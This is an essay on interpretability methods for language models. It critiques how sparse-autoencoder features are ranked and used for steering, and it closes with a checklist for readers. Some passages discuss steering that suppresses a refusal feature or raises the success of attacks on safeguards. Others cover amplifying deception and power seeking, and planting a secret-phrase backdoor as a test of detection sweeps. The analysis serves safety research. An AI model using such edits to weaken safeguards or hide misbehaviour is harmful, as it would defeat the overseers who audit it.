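Many researchers steer models using the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen tested this practice on four models and eleven tasks. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed that probability. Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large.

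They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall figures agree with it. When removing a single feature changed the score, a gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A regression on the feature's activity was correct in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, partly because the regression often predicted no change, which counted as an error. The regression used only the feature's activity at the last token, but many features fire earlier in the prompt.

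A feature can appear influential in a correlation-based ranking only because it fires alongside one that is. More generally, a set of prompts provides information only about the activations they produce. Guo, Li and Chen prove that if an edit moves the activation outside the span of the observed differences, no statistic computed from those observations can determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the network. In their data, a median of 99.94% to 99.97% of a steering edit's length lay outside this span.

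That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because almost any edit would lie nearly entirely outside the span of the prompt differences. Each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so their differences spanned at most ten directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The result shows why correlations from a few prompts cannot replace an intervention, but it does not show that steering produces off-manifold activations.

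On new prompts, removing up to ten features chosen by gradient had a larger effect than removing those chosen by correlation, for every combination of model and task. The gradient also did better on average than the activation-based importance method in three of the four models. Interactions accounted for most of the gap between the gradient's prediction and the actual joint effect in only one model, Gemma 2 9B.

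Features that predict errors may not help correct them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that SAE features could distinguish right from wrong answers moderately well. They then changed 55 selected features one at a time. In 41,280 interventions on the question or the answer options, they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. Changing random features corrected 8 answers and made 13 wrong in 28,545 interventions. The selected features had more influence than random ones, but changing them was about as likely to make an answer wrong as to correct it.

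Many predictive features seem to respond to the format of the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each feature depended on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the options and properties of the text. They flagged features that were in the top fifth on any of these measures. Of the features chosen by their adaptation of an earlier method, HalluSAE, 95.5% were flagged in every setting where the method selected them. For comparison, about 59% of all features would be flagged in a given setting if the four measures were independent.

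A clear label is not a much better guide. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for three models and had a language model judge how interpretable their features were and how useful they were for steering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared.

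### Consistency and side effects

A feature with a real effect may still affect different prompts in different ways. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature from up to 64 contexts in which it was active and checked whether the resulting changes across all of the model's logits pointed in a common direction. Only 25 of the 10,632 country-related features with enough data had one consistent direction, as did only 3 of the 239 features selected for copying, translation and similar tasks.

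These results are more worrying for steering than for ranking. A feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit for "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Its effect on the logit difference between right and wrong answers could be steady across prompts even if its effect on the whole vocabulary varies. A ranking based on that difference could still be sound, but adding the same direction to every prompt would not reliably produce the same words.

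Duan tried to predict such problems without intervening. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how consistently adding each one changed the logits. Duan also counted how many features in a later layer changed, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Properties such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.59 with this consistency.

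Duan then used these predictions to pick features and tested the picked features on new text. They were more consistent than features with poor predictions in GPT-2 (0.61 against 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) and in Pythia, but not in Gemma or Llama. They had fewer side effects in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, but not clearly in Pythia. In Llama, the picked features scored only 0.22 for consistency. Such a screen can reduce the number of features to test, but the researcher still has to measure their side effects.

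Many studies omit those measurements. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case where adding harmful intent to questions lowered a model's accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing one refusal feature raised it to 93%. The original report includes no broad test of what else the suppression changed. Suppressing a direction can also have side effects that its label doesn't indicate. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, overlapped about equally with activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. Suppressing it could therefore make the model less likely to agree with true statements.

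### What an amplified behaviour proves

A model that begins to deceive when a researcher turns up a feature may already have had a disposition to deceive. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) supports this view. It found that hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, while steering often failed to make models follow complex formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. It suggests that the misaligned behaviours are like "primitive" drives.

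The other interpretation is that a large enough push creates the behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering as moving activations away from those the network normally produces, with later layers becoming less reliable as the distance grows. Random directions can also change a model's behaviour, as they did in the steering-grid study's controls, and so can directions with harmless labels. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering a Qwen model towards shorter answers made attacks on its safeguards more successful. This probably doesn't mean that the model has a hidden harmful tendency linked to brevity.

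However, the size of the push may not fully explain the damage to safety. Removing a single component from the conciseness direction reduced that damage and preserved the effect on length. This suggests that some of the damage comes from overlap with a direction involved in safety, rather than from general disruption. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studies the same problem with directions for traits such as openness, which have no explicit link to refusal.

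The fact that a behaviour is easy to amplify is weak evidence that the model is disposed to it. A model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a novel, and amplifying that representation may make the model write deceptively whether or not it otherwise would. Formatting rules may be hard to amplify simply because they require planning. But if amplifying a feature produces a coherent, specific behaviour that random directions of the same size do not, the model must at least be capable of that behaviour. This does not settle whether the model uses the capability when the feature is not amplified.

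Three kinds of evidence would help to decide. The first is whether ordinary prompts that activate the feature also produce the behaviour. The researcher should search a large collection of prompts, without steering, and compare those that activate the feature with similar ones that don't. Choosing prompts by topic isn't enough, because a feature can fail to activate on text that closely resembles its activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features that were easy to describe, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples.

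Suppression provides the second kind of evidence. If the feature causes the behaviour on those ordinary prompts, turning it down should make the behaviour less common, and turning down random features by the same amount should not. If nothing changes, other features may be producing the behaviour instead, so the researcher should suppress related features together before ruling the feature out. The refusal case above is a good example, because the model was already refusing before anyone edited it.

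The third check is whether the behaviour appears at strengths the feature reaches in real use. Guo, Li and Chen found that gradients predicted the direction of steering effects for nearly all features at their highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features, so the response there is often not just a larger version of the normal one. Coherence can also fall quickly. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, more than 88% of replies were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at strength 4.

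If all three kinds of evidence agree, it is fair to say that the model is disposed towards the behaviour on that kind of prompt. If the behaviour appears only under strong amplification, the study has shown only what an edited model can do. The behaviour may still be a safety problem, especially for models with public weights, because attackers could make the same edit.

### Why a clean sweep does not prove safety

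The first reason a sweep can miss harmful behaviour is that it samples too few replies. With 7 strengths and 20 prompts, each feature gets 140 replies. Even if none is harmful, the true average rate could be as high as about 2%, using a 95% confidence limit. The harm may also be concentrated in one combination of prompt and strength. If that combination produces harm half the time, a single sample has a 50% chance of missing it.

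The dictionary may also lack the relevant feature, or have one that covers only part of the concept. Tian and colleagues found that as dictionaries grow wider, the average feature becomes less likely to fire on text where it should. For example, a general mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because a narrower feature fires instead. Similarly, amplifying a deception feature might not produce a kind of deception that has its own feature. A sweep that changes one feature at a time can also miss a behaviour that needs two features together.

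A positive control would make a clean result more informative. The researcher could train a copy of the model to misbehave in response to a secret phrase, then run the same sweep on the copy without the phrase. If the sweep fails to find the planted behaviour, finding nothing in the original model is weak evidence that it has no hidden misbehaviour. Even if the sweep succeeds, behaviour that arose during ordinary training may be harder to find.

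### A checklist for readers

For a ranking:

- Do the researchers state the intervention distribution, the score and the prompts, and does the order hold when they change?
- Do they give intervals for the ranks and results for dummy and random features?
- Does removing the top features together do more damage on fresh prompts than removing the top features from a cheaper method?
- Could the procedure find a planted redundant pair?
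- Did they try another SAE, and did they measure the influence of the part that the SAE leaves out?

For a sweep:

- How do the strengths compare with the feature's highest natural activation, and is the text still coherent there?
- Do random directions of the same size produce the same behaviour?
- Does the behaviour occur on unedited prompts that activate the feature, and does suppression reduce it?
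- What else did the edit change?
- If the sweep found nothing, would it have found a behaviour that the researchers had planted?
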